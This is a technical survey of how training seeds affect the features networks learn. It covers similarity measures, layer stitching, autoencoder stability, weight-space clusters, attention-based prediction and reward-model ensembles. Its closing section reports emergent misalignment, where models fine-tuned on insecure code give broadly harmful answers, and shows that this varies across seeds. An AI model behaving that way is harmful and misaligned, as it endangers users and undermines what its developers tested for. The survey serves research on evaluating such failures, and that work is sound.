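They also attribute the measures' different performance to how each one weights the directions in which activations vary. Suppose two networks' activations vary along the same directions but by different amounts, λᵢ in one and μᵢ in the other. The Procrustes distance is then the sum of (λᵢ − μᵢ)², so every direction contributes. CKA depends on the products λᵢ²μᵢ², so the directions with the most variation dominate. The correlations in CCA ignore the amounts, which gives too much influence to noisy directions with little variation. This may be why CCA-based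 measures exaggerate the differences between seeds.

Newer measures do somewhat better. Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, combine several layers before comparing networks. They convert each layer's table of similarities between inputs into the step probabilities of a random walk over the inputs, then multiply these probability tables, so that the walk takes one step per layer. Applying CKA to the combined tables raised the correlation to 0.41 on the antonym test and 0.20 on the numbers test. This was the best of the measures they compared there, but it would still misjudge many individual networks.

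Khandait and Gerken also tested 24 existing measures on groups of ten networks that differed only in their seed, this time on ordinary test data. CKA's correlation with differences in accuracy was 0.36 for one image classifier, ResNet18, and −0.20 for another, VGG19. For BERT, CKA's correlation was −0.06 with differences in accuracy but 0.48 with differences in the networks' outputs. So a measure that works for one design and one kind of behaviour may not work for another.

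Similarity scores may be more useful for comparing training methods than for comparing individual networks. Heljakka and colleagues trained groups of small image classifiers with different learning rates and batch sizes, changing only the seed within each group. They then picked the 1,000 test images on which the networks disagreed least. The similarity of the networks' activations on those images predicted well which groups would disagree most on the full test set, while the amount of disagreement on the same images did not predict this. The result concerns the average spread within a group, so it does not show which networks differ or what features they use.

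### Joining the layers of two networks

Layer stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations, which similarity measures don't show. It feeds the activations from the early layers of one network into the later layers of another and measures the combined network's accuracy.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, took the ten of McCoy and colleagues' BERTs that did best on the word-overlap sentences and the ten that did worst. They stitched together all 190 pairs and tested them on ordinary sentences. The best ten seemed to use grammar to some extent, although they reached only about 50% accuracy on the word-overlap sentences, while the worst ten relied on shared words.

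Joining two networks from the same group barely reduced accuracy at any layer. Joining networks from different groups also barely reduced accuracy in the early layers, but clearly reduced it when the join came after about three quarters of the layers. CKA showed the same pattern, with lower similarity between the groups than within them in the late layers. Brown and colleagues conclude that all the networks build similar general-purpose activations in the early layers and diverge in the late ones.

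This late split need not conflict with Ding and colleagues' finding that CKA in the last layer barely tracked off-distribution accuracy, because the two teams asked different questions. Brown and colleagues compared the two extremes, which are easier to tell apart than 100 networks spread over the whole range. They knew each network's group in advance and did not try to recover the groups from the scores.

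The direct joins also depended on all 100 networks having started from the same pretrained model, because fine-tuning seems to have left their units in corresponding places. With independent seeds, a direct join would fail even between relabelled copies, so researchers would first have to match the units or train a small connecting layer. A trained layer can introduce errors of its own, so researchers should also stitch each network to itself for comparison. When Brown and colleagues did this with other language models, the stitched networks performed worse than the originals, although a layer that simply copied the activations would have preserved performance.

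If two networks can be joined without losing training accuracy, that does not show that they use the same feature. When A's hidden layer feeds B's output weights, the combined network outputs *s*, which is always right in training, even though B on its own outputs *t*.

### When the measuring tool has its own seed

Another way to compare activations is to break them down into parts that people can interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations of one layer by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then try to work out what each dictionary entry responds to, such as a particular word or a type of phrase. (The literature calls these entries features, but they are not features in the sense of colour and shape.)

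The autoencoder's training also depends on a random seed. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of the same GPT-2 model, changing only the autoencoders' starting weights. Each autoencoder learned a dictionary of 16,384 entries, up to 64 of which could be active at once. They counted an entry as reappearing in another dictionary if that dictionary had an entry pointing in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

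About 52% of entries reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. The unstable entries were active less often and had less effect. Removing them hardly reduced reconstruction quality, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable entries as stable ones. Substrings were mentioned in 39% of the automatically generated descriptions of unstable entries and 11% of those of stable entries. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8%.

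Together, however, the unstable entries covered a subspace, a flat slice of the activation space, that was much the same from one autoencoder to the next, so they were not just noise. Any two directions in a plane that don't lie along the same line can describe every point in it, so two autoencoders can learn the same plane but different directions within it.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data built from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty of the directions were unrelated, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but an entry for the plane had about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable entries, but not that it explains all the unstable entries in GPT-2.

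The main experiment used the same GPT-2 network throughout, so all of this variation came from the autoencoders. On average, about a quarter of the entries in one autoencoder's dictionary had no counterpart in another's. Someone who trained one autoencoder on each of two networks could easily mistake such a gap for a difference between the networks.

To avoid this, researchers can train several autoencoders on each network and check whether dictionaries from different networks differ more than dictionaries from the same one. They should compare entries by the inputs that activate them, because a direction in one network's activation space has no fixed counterpart in a separately trained network's. A plausible description does not show that an entry is stable. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, automatic descriptions could still score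 well, but few of the entries were stable.

### What a high or low score justifies

A high score shows that the two layers arrange the tested inputs in a similar way, but the networks may still behave differently on other inputs, or even on the same ones, as A and B show.

A low score means that the layers differ in some way the measure doesn't ignore. The difference could be in the features they learned, but it could also be in the scale of some units or, as Theiss and colleagues proved, in activity that has no effect on the output. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) gives an example from ordinary training, comparing 20 pairs of networks that had different training histories and then received the same further training. After 10,000 updates, paired networks differed in accuracy by 0.25 percentage points on average and disagreed on 2.7% of predictions, but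 the difference in their activations was still clearly above zero.

Heljakka and colleagues make the stronger claim that any difference in representation means the predictions would differ on some input. Two of the small colour-scoring networks in the first section are a counterexample, because their hidden activity differs but they give the same output on every possible input.

A score needs a baseline from networks whose behaviour is already known. It can help choose which other networks from the same training procedure to test first if pairs that agree on a disagreement set consistently score higher than pairs that don't, but not if the two groups overlap. Establishing whether two networks behave differently still requires comparing their outputs.

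Similarity measures are better suited to locating a difference that a behavioural test has already found. Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two networks' outputs differ substantially, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. Comparing the networks layer by layer can suggest where to look, as it did for the BERTs.

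## When weights or internal patterns do predict behaviour

Comparing weights and activations usually predicts poorly how seeds will differ off-distribution, but there are exceptions. Text classifiers fine-tuned from one pretrained model can form clusters that are visible in their weights, and models in different clusters make different mistakes on unfamiliar sentences. In small transformers, the way a model processes ordinary inputs can indicate which of two rules it will follow off-distribution. These results depend on conditions that many collections of seeds don't meet.

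### Clusters among fine-tuned networks

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, studied the 100 BERTs that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. They picked the five most accurate and the five least accurate on the word-overlap sentences. They then measured the loss on ordinary sentences along straight lines from one network's weights to another's, without matching any units. Networks in the same group were well connected, but large loss barriers tended to separate the two groups.

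To compare all the networks, Juneja and colleagues needed a measure that catches every bump on the line. The loss barrier compares the loss along the line with values interpolated between its two ends, so it can miss a bump in the middle if the loss dips on both sides. The convexity gap is the highest barrier on any part of the line:

CG(θ₁, θ₂) = max over γ and β from 0 to 1 of B(γθ₁ + (1 − γ)θ₂, βθ₁ + (1 − β)θ₂)

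where B is the loss barrier between two points. Suppose the loss is 0.50 at both ends, 0.30 a quarter and three quarters of the way along, and 0.45 in the middle. The loss never exceeds 0.50, so the barrier over the whole line is zero. Between the two low points, however, the loss rises from 0.30 to 0.45, which gives a convexity gap of 0.15.

Juneja and colleagues estimated the gap for every pair from 11 points on the line and 512 ordinary examples. They then used the gaps to divide the networks into two clusters, without any information about the networks' off-distribution behaviour. A network's position relative to the clusters predicted its accuracy on the word-overlap sentences. The correlation was −0.65 even with half as many examples, compared with −0.49 when they used the ordinary loss barrier.

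The 12 networks in the smaller cluster seemed to treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words. The other 88 took more account of grammar but were prone to accepting any complete phrase or clause of the first sentence as true. This shortcut fails on sentences like "If the doctor slept, the lawyer left", which does not imply "the doctor slept". The smaller cluster tended to do better on sentences of this kind, but neither cluster had learned the intended rule.

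Juneja and colleagues repeated the analysis with 100 BERTs trained to recognise when two questions mean the same thing. The off-distribution test used pairs with reordered words, which can change the meaning. The F1 scores for this task combine the share of reported duplicates that are real with the share of real duplicates found. The table gives each cluster's mean, with the standard deviation in brackets. The last column gives the difference between the means divided by the larger cluster's standard deviation.

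| Task and test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, ordinary sentences (accuracy) | 84.4% (0.2) | 83.9% (0.2) | 2.5 |
| Inference, word overlap (accuracy) | 30.1% (11.0) | 9.6% (3.3) | 1.9 |
| Paraphrase, ordinary questions (F1) | 87.9% (0.1) | 87.2% (0.2) | 7.0 |
| Paraphrase, reordered words (F1) | 43.6% (0.5) | 42.4% (0.4) | 2.4 |

On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, one of 48 networks accounted for all the large gaps. It also had the best off-distribution score, but one network is too few to establish a pattern.

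Sharpness, another property of the weights, was a poor predictor of accuracy on the word-overlap sentences. It measures how much the loss can rise when the weights change slightly, and researchers have long debated whether flatter (less sharp) solutions generalise better. In the experiments with finite groups, the loss, the size of the weights and a complexity estimate also did not reveal which rule an individual network had learned. All of these measures describe one network at a time, whereas the convexity gap describes how two networks are placed relative to each other.

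Juneja and colleagues measured the gaps between the paraphrase networks at three stages of fine-tuning to check whether longer training would move every network into the same cluster. Some networks near the boundary of the smaller cluster drifted towards the larger one, but those near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre. This suggests that researchers could predict the final cluster of a network near a centre before training ends.

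### Why a shared start makes weights comparable

These comparisons worked without unit matching because all the networks started from the same pretrained weights. Pretraining had already given each hidden unit a role, and fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly. Suppose the starting weights of any two units in a layer are at least a distance D apart, and fine-tuning moves no unit by more than *r*. After two separate fine-tuning runs, the two versions of a unit are at most 2*r* apart, while versions of different units are at least D − 2*r* apart. If *r* is less than D/4, each unit is closest to its own counterpart, so the best match leaves every unit in place.

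Juneja and colleagues ran the weight-matching methods from *Git Re-Basin* on their networks, and the methods left the units in their original order. They caution that the methods may have missed a better relabelling.

Once relabelling was no longer a factor, the straight-line distance between two networks' weights, which is so uninformative for independently trained networks, also produced strong clusters and predicted off-distribution accuracy. Juneja and colleagues say the distance may matter more than the barriers. Because it also takes much less compute to measure, it is worth trying first on networks fine-tuned from one model.

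Juneja and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained from scratch had loss barriers between them even when they started from the same random weights. Yao and colleagues note that a low-loss straight line between two networks usually requires either a shared early part of training or explicit matching. Units take on their roles early in training, so the same unit can end up with different roles in runs that separate before then.

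Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model don't always form clusters. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was pretrained for longer. When Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned it on the inference task, the barriers were about as large as BERT's, but the networks formed no clear clusters and handled the word-overlap sentences much better. The clusters among BERTs also largely disappeared when they trained the final classification layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network. A threshold chosen for one pretrained model or training method may therefore be useless for another.

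### Do the clusters only separate good networks from bad ones?

The larger clusters also did better on ordinary examples, so the convexity gap could merely be detecting poorly trained networks, which do worse on everything.

For the inference task, Juneja and colleagues reply that the clusters overlap less off-distribution. All 12 networks in the smaller cluster were at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's mean on the word-overlap sentences, but the best of them was only 1.0 below it on ordinary sentences. However, the gap between the cluster means, in standard deviations, is larger on ordinary sentences, so this reply depends on the choice of statistic. The better argument is that the smaller cluster does better on sentences that reveal use of the clause shortcut, which generally poor quality would not explain.

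On the paraphrase task, the objection is harder to answer. The clusters differ by seven standard deviations on ordinary questions but by only 2.4 on the reordered ones. Juneja and colleagues accept that the reordering test may not capture the real difference between these clusters. They also measured the gaps and the ordinary scores on the same validation data, which may exaggerate the link between them. Anyone using the convexity gap should check whether it predicts off-distribution behaviour better than ordinary accuracy does, because ordinary accuracy takes almost no compute to measure, while comparing all pairs of 100 networks took 114 GPU-hours.

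### Mechanistic similarity

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, tried to turn the link between barriers and features into a general principle. They assume that independent factors, such as an object's shape and its background, generate each input. An intervention sets one factor to a chosen value and leaves the others alone. A network is invariant to interventions on factor *i* if they don't increase its loss on average:

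L(original data) = average over values α of L(data with factor *i* set to α)

Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to interventions on the same factors. The agent that chooses a direction from *s*, the side of the yellow object, is invariant to interventions on *t*, the side of the line. The agent that uses *t* is instead invariant to interventions on *s*, so the two are mechanistically dissimilar.

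This definition of mechanistic similarity depends only on behaviour, so two networks with the same outputs on every input always count as similar, however different their internal workings. It also ignores how strongly a network responds to each factor. A network that outputs 0.9*s* + 0.1*t* and one that outputs 0.1*s* + 0.9*t* count as similar because both are sensitive to both factors, yet they send an agent in opposite directions whenever *s* and *t* differ. Researchers should therefore compare how much each intervention raises the loss, as well as whether it does.

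### Does a remaining barrier imply different features?

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two trained networks are mechanistically dissimilar if a barrier remains between them after accounting for the symmetries of their design. Their experiments support this, but they have not proved it in general.

Some networks were trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with a small added box whose position depended on the class. These networks relied on the box, while networks trained on the original photographs ignored it. Every straight line between the two kinds of network crossed a barrier of high loss, even after activation matching, although a simple low-loss curve connected them. The two kinds of network had different training data, so the experiment did not test whether different seeds alone produce such barriers.

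The box-reliant networks were also fine-tuned on photographs without boxes. With small steps, a network usually stayed connected to its original version and still responded to the box. With large steps, a barrier appeared between the two versions, and the network stopped responding to the box.

Their own fine-tuning method creates a barrier by rewarding a high loss partway along the line to the original network. It also trains the network to respond alike to images with and without boxes. In one test, 60% of the original training images had boxes, and fine-tuning used 2,500 images without them. To measure reliance on the box, the researchers replaced the object in each photograph but kept the box. After ordinary fine-tuning with medium steps, the network still predicted the class indicated by the box for 83.4% of these images. After the new method, it did so for 8.8%, which is about chance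 level. Without the barrier term, the method did not remove the reliance on the box. With only the barrier term, networks sometimes learned to avoid the class indicated by the box, so a barrier can force a change of mechanism without determining what the new mechanism will be.

Lubana and colleagues set out to prove something closer to the reverse of the conjecture. Their theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units whose outgoing weights are all equal, positive and fixed. It states that if two such networks fit the data perfectly but rely on features of different complexity, no relabelling can remove the barrier between them. Here, a feature's complexity is the number of straight pieces a network needs to separate the classes using that feature.

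The first part of the argument shows that matched units must be active on the same inputs. Suppose a unit's weighted sum for some input is 3 in one network and −1 in the other. Its responses are 3 and 0, which average 1.5, but the averaged unit has a sum of 1 and responds with only 1. All outgoing weights are positive, so no other unit can make up the shortfall, and the averaged network gives the wrong output for that input.

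According to the second part, features of different complexity require units that are active on different shares of the inputs, so the units can't all match. This part is weaker because it infers these shares from the feature's complexity without deriving them from training.

The conjecture is therefore the converse of the theorem, which infers a barrier from different features. Proving the conjecture would require showing that networks with the same invariances can always be connected. Lubana and colleagues show that two of their simplified networks can be connected if their matched units are active on the same inputs, because each averaged network then outputs the average of two correct answers. But they don't prove that networks with the same invariances must have such units. Even so, *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) cites the conjecture as an established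 result.

The condition about symmetries matters too. Networks A and D from the first section compute the same function, and both give a yellow line a score of 1. If we average their weights, the line scores 0.875 with the units in one order and 0.85 in the other. Relabelling removes this barrier only if we normalise the units' scales first.

Lubana and colleagues expect such cases to be rare because training tends to balance the scales of the layers. But Theus and colleagues found that in transformers, relabelling alone could leave barriers that accounting for a wider set of symmetries removed. Kiss and colleagues note that the first demonstrations of matching worked only for very wide networks with a particular kind of normalisation, and that later methods extended them. So a barrier that remains after matching may mean only that the matching was incomplete.

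### Why a missing barrier proves little

If no barrier remains, the networks may still rely on different features. The agents that follow *s* and *t* have no barrier between them, as the section on unit matching showed. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that there is also no barrier between any two linear networks that fit the training data, whichever features they use.

They consider this unlikely to matter in practice, arguing that a network trained on data with several equally complex features will learn all of them, so no two networks will end up with different ones. But Allen-Zhu and Li proved that chance can leave a network with only one of two equally strong features, and the XOR networks of Theiss and colleagues split almost evenly between two features. Seeds are most likely to learn different features when neither feature is much easier to learn, and the theorem does not apply in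 that case.

### Attention patterns that predict a rule

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify sequences of brackets and looked inside each network for a sign of the rule it had learned. One rule accepts a sequence if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The other also requires proper nesting, so that no closing bracket comes before its partner. Every training sequence satisfied both rules or neither. The disagreement set contained 1,000 sequences that satisfy only the first rule, such as "())(".

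All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary sequences. On the disagreement set, many followed the counting rule almost exactly and accepted everything, while others rejected most or all of the sequences, as the nesting rule requires. A third cluster, made up of 18 networks, accepted a sequence if its first bracket was an opening one.

None of these 18 used the first-bracket rule on ordinary data, where it would have failed on half of the sequences that should be rejected. Li and colleagues suspect the rule was left over from early training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. Some other networks seemed to pass through the same stage. A disagreement set built for two rules can reveal a third if researchers look at individual answers as well as the overall score.

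Depth and weight decay strongly affected the outcome:

| Layers | Without weight decay | Effect of weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counting or first bracket (18 of 30 networks) | All follow the counting rule |
| 2 | Mostly towards nesting | Stronger tendency towards nesting |
| 3 | Widely varied | Stronger tendency towards counting |

Weight decay made behaviour more consistent, but the rule it favoured depended on depth. Li and colleagues found that changing either the starting weights or the data order, with all other settings fixed, could change accuracy on the disagreement set by more than 90 percentage points.

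The internal sign was in the attention heads, which assign each position in the sequence a weight that determines how much information to take from it. Each network gave its answer at a marker at the end of the sequence, so Li and colleagues examined the attention weights there. At some positions, the closing brackets up to and including that point outnumber the opening ones. In "())(", this is true only of the third position. Li and colleagues counted a head as hierarchical if its weights separated these positions from all others in at least 80% of the ordinary sequences that contained both kinds.

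One-layer networks had no hierarchical heads. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the disagreement set. Of all the networks that rejected more than half, 68% had such a head. The head was therefore strong evidence for the nesting rule, but its absence was much weaker evidence against it. The head also provided information that the network's depth and training settings did not.

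A similar test worked for 79 transformers that turned statements into questions, the task Qin and colleagues had studied. The relevant heads were those that attended to the main auxiliary verb just before the network produced the question. Of the networks with such a head, 76% mostly followed the correct grammatical rule off-distribution. Of all the networks that mostly followed the rule, 85% had such a head.

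### Prediction without causation

Li and colleagues then tested whether the hierarchical heads caused the behaviour they predicted. They forced the heads to spread their attention evenly over all earlier positions, which removes the pattern but leaves the rest of the network intact. The results depended on the type of head:

- Violation-detecting heads always attend more to positions where closing brackets are ahead. Removing the pattern from networks with these heads made them follow the nesting rule less.
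- Sign-matching heads attend to whichever kind of position the sequence ends on. Removing the pattern from networks with these heads made them follow the nesting rule *more*.

Sign-matching heads were by far the more common type, so the best predictor of the nesting rule usually worked against it. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads may be a side effect of learning to nest, or may malfunction on unfamiliar sequences. In the question task, removing the pattern barely changed behaviour.

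The same intervention lowered accuracy on ordinary brackets by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on ordinary and off-distribution accuracy were weakly correlated (0.24). A component that seems unimportant on ordinary data may therefore matter a lot on off-distribution data.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a language model's answers would be correct. Internal signals with a causal role worked better off-distribution than signals chosen without regard to causation. This conclusion differs from that of Li and colleagues, but the two results are compatible because Huang and colleagues predicted the correctness of individual outputs, while Li and colleagues predicted which rule each network in a population had learned. A side effect can identify a rule if it reliably accompanies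 that rule across the population. But a new training method could break the association without changing how the rule works, so the association needs rechecking whenever training changes.

Neither result makes such prediction routine. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes predicting off-distribution behaviour from a network's internals as promising, but says that detecting failures to generalise remains a significant challenge.

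### Checking an internal measure on held-out seeds

An internal measure can replace a behavioural test only after it has predicted the results of that test on networks from the same training procedure. A measure that compares weights also requires networks that share a pretrained start or whose hidden units can be matched reliably. Since checking the measure requires a disagreement set, it saves effort mainly when the behavioural test takes a lot of work or there are many more networks to sort. When nobody yet knows which features to test, researchers can also use clusters in the convexity gap to choose which networks to compare, then look for inputs on which those networks disagree.

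To validate a measure, researchers can take these steps:

1. Train networks from many seeds and set some aside before examining any of them.
2. Use the rest to choose the measure, the layer and the threshold, with behaviour on the disagreement set as the correct answer.
3. Write down a prediction for each held-out network, then run the behavioural test.
4. Compare the errors with those of simple predictors, such as ordinary accuracy, the training settings, or always guessing the most common outcome.

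The last comparison matters because one outcome is often much more common than the other. With clusters of 88 and 12, always guessing the larger one is right 88% of the time. Researchers therefore need to report the error rate for each outcome separately. If 30 held-out networks include four from the smaller cluster and the measure identifies all four, the 95% upper limit on the share it misses is still 53%. To get about 30 networks from the smaller cluster, researchers would have to hold out 250 seeds.

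The held-out networks must also be as new to the measure as the networks researchers will eventually apply it to. If those will be fine-tuned from a new pretrained model, researchers should hold out all the networks from at least one pretrained model, and preferably several. Otherwise, the measure may succeed by relying on quirks of a pretrained model that was used to develop it.

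## Applying the tests to language models that are costly to retrain

Ramanauskas and Şimşek could train hundreds of maze agents because each run took about 40 minutes. A large language model first learns to predict text in a long stage called pretraining. Developers usually run this stage only once, so nobody sees what another seed would have produced. Researchers can instead repeat only the fine-tuning, study smaller models that others have pretrained from several seeds, or reinitialise part of the trained model. These options take less compute, but each varies only some of what a new pretraining seed would change.

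### Repeating only the fine-tuning

Suppose a model's score on a disagreement set is

Y = μ + p + f

where μ is the average over all seeds, p is the effect of the pretraining seed and f is the effect of the fine-tuning seed. If p and f are independent, with standard deviations σₚ and σ_f, the variance of Y is σₚ² + σ_f². Ten fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model all have the same p, so their spread estimates only σ_f. If σₚ is 12 points and σ_f is 5, the ten runs will have a standard deviation of about 5 points, but repeating the whole process would give 13.

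A developer who will deploy only versions of this one pretrained model can treat p as a fixed property of the model, and tests of those versions include the effect of p. The missing variation matters when the developer wants to claim that the training method is safe, or to use the method on the next pretrained model.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured both kinds of variation in reward models. A reward model scores a language model's answers by predicting which ones people will prefer, and developers use the scores to train the language model. The researchers pretrained T5, an older language model, from five seeds at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the largest reward models' choices matched people's preferences 71.4% of the time,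 with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

The reward models disagreed much more when the researchers used them to choose between answers. Given 16 candidate answers, two reward models with different pretraining seeds ranked different answers first more than half the time. Reward models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more often. Reinforcement learning against one reward model increased the disagreement, because the language model moved towards answers that that reward model scored highly.

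An ensemble of reward models should therefore help most if their pretraining seeds differ. Let b be an error that all the reward models share, and let p and f now be the errors that come from each seed. The expected squared error of an average of five is

- b² + σₚ² + σ_f²/5 with one pretraining seed and five fine-tuning seeds
- b² + σₚ²/5 + σ_f²/5 with five pretraining seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues found the expected order. They used their largest reward models to choose the best of several summaries, then used a still bigger one to compare each choice with an ordinary summary. The choice scored higher 85.3% of the time for single reward models, 87.3% for ensembles with one pretraining seed and 90% for ensembles with five.

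Adding more seeds does not remove b, so seeds that agree may all be making the same mistake. For example, after reinforcement learning for helpfulness with three of the five individual reward models, and also with the ensemble, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data.

Later theory supports using ensembles under certain conditions. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a reward model is close enough to the intended reward on the original language model's outputs, the gains from training against it carry over to the intended reward. It also derives how fast ensembles converge when their members come from different training runs. An ensemble that converges to a shared mistake would still not be close enough to the intended reward.

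### Models pretrained from several seeds

Researchers need several pretrained models to observe σₚ directly. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 BERT models in *The MultiBERTs*, each pretrained with different starting weights and data order. Pretraining each model took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips.

They used the copies to study gender bias in systems that work out which person a pronoun refers to. The test sentences covered 60 occupations. The bias score was the correlation between how strongly a system linked each occupation to one gender and that occupation's gender balance in the United States. Accuracy hardly varied with the pretraining seed (62.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points), but the bias score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Someone who tested only one copy could have concluded that BERT was nearly unbiased or strongly biased, depending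 on the copy.

The researchers then trained each copy further on text with randomly swapped pronouns. The average bias score fell from 0.423 to 0.261, and scores afterwards ranged from about 0.0 to 0.4. This range overlaps with the range before the treatment, so comparing one treated copy with an untreated copy from another seed could have suggested that the treatment increased bias. Comparing each copy with its own earlier version avoids this problem.

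Sellam and colleagues also introduced the Multi-Bootstrap, which accounts for the limited number of both seeds and test items. It repeatedly resamples the seeds and items with replacement and recalculates the average score each time. The spread of these averages estimates the uncertainty. Ignoring either source of uncertainty would have overstated the evidence when they compared the short treatment with pretraining entirely on swapped text. The p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both.

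van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, extended the idea to models that generate text. Their collection has ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with 154 saved versions of each run. Accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from two of the largest models whose training loss had spiked. Individual answers matched less well. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. By the end of training it was about 0.5 on two science tests. If a test has four options and the models choose each equally often, a κ of 0.5 means that they give the same answer to 62.5% of questions.

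Small models are unsure of many answers, so this disagreement does not necessarily mean that they learned different features. Van der Wal and colleagues likewise attribute much of the variation in their gender-bias scores to unreliable tests.

Published sets are useful for checking whether a test or an internal measure works across pretraining seeds, but their models are small. A trait that varies across small models might be stable across large ones, or the reverse. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten models with 7 billion parameters, but its developers did not release the saved versions. Some published Pythia models have the same starting weights, so users should also check that they differ in the set they use.

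### Reinitialising part of a trained model

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, introduced new randomness into trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters by replacing the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random values. They then trained all the weights further on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test on many subjects, using 80 seeds for each mixture.

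The results for the smaller model depended on how much of the mixture was MMLU:

| Share of MMLU questions in training | Accuracy of the 80 smaller models |
|---|---|
| 5% | Mostly near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Above 20% | All around 25% or more |

Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a score near 0% means the model did not answer in the required format. With a 10% share, some seeds relearned the format and others didn't. All 80 of the larger models relearned it from the same mixture.

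Scores can form two clusters just because a test gives credit only for exactly correct answers. Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct answers, which changes smoothly, and still found separate clusters. They checked this with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of scores departs from the closest distribution with a single peak. A departure this large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. The training losses, however, formed a single smooth peak, so they did not reveal that the models differed in this way.

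The method takes far less compute than pretraining 80 models, but every copy keeps the same lower layers. If pretraining fixed a preference in those layers, all 80 copies may inherit it. The spread also describes how models relearn a damaged skill, which may differ from how they first learned it. The spread could even depend on how the researchers repair the damage, much as the clusters among Juneja and colleagues' BERTs depended on how the new final layer was trained. A developer who used partial reinitialisation to study values would also have to repeat the safety training, because the new random layers would disrupt its effects.

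To avoid some of these limits, Zhao and colleagues also trained small models from scratch, again with 80 seeds per setting. One task, also used by Qin and colleagues, was to turn statements into questions. When 90% of the relevant training sentences favoured the correct grammatical rule, three-layer models clustered around 70% on the sentences that separate the two rules. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models applied a rule more consistently, but the seed still affected which rule they applied. Greater size therefore produced a split in this experiment, whereas it had removed the one in the MMLU experiment.

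### What one run per size can show

Developers often train one model at each of several sizes and look for the size at which an ability appears. Zhao and colleagues argue that a sudden jump in performance can result from a gradual change in the probability that a training run succeeds. They trained models from 200 seeds at each size to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than any in training. The most common score rose abruptly with size, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. On a similar counting task, they could pick one seed whose scores jumped with size and another whose scores rose almost in a straight line.

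Single runs can be misleading. Suppose the chance of success is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four increasing sizes, and a developer trains one model at each. The developer has a 54% chance of seeing one clean jump from failure to success, at a size determined by luck, and a 39% chance of seeing a larger model fail after a smaller one has succeeded. Otherwise, all four models succeed or all four fail.

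The same reasoning applies to tests for misconduct. If one large model passes, that is evidence about that model, but half of the training runs using the same recipe might still produce models that fail.

### Emergent misalignment across seeds

In 2025, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Broadly harmful behavior that results from narrow fine-tuning is called emergent misalignment. At least two rules fit such training data, one to write insecure code and one to behave harmfully in general.

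In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models with two fine-tuning seeds each. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, to subtract the effects of fine-tuning on code in general. Another language model scored the copies' answers to 240 unrelated prompts on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows how much worse the insecure-code copy scored. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

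| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Schreiber and Goldstein count the first two models as consistently misaligned and the other three as inconsistent. The remaining seven showed no significant effect. But a significant result for one seed and a non-significant result for another do not show that the seeds differ. Llama's 0.99 is close to Qwen3-235B's 1.02, yet only Qwen3-235B's result counts as misalignment. Researchers would have to test the difference between the two runs to show that the seed matters, and two runs are too few to show how results are distributed across seeds.

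The timing of the misconduct also varied between seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last saved version before the misconduct became significant. For Qwen3-235B, this was step 24 of 40 with one seed, when the model had learned 97% of the coding task, and step 12 with the other, when it had learned 75%. A stopping point chosen from one run may therefore be too late for another.

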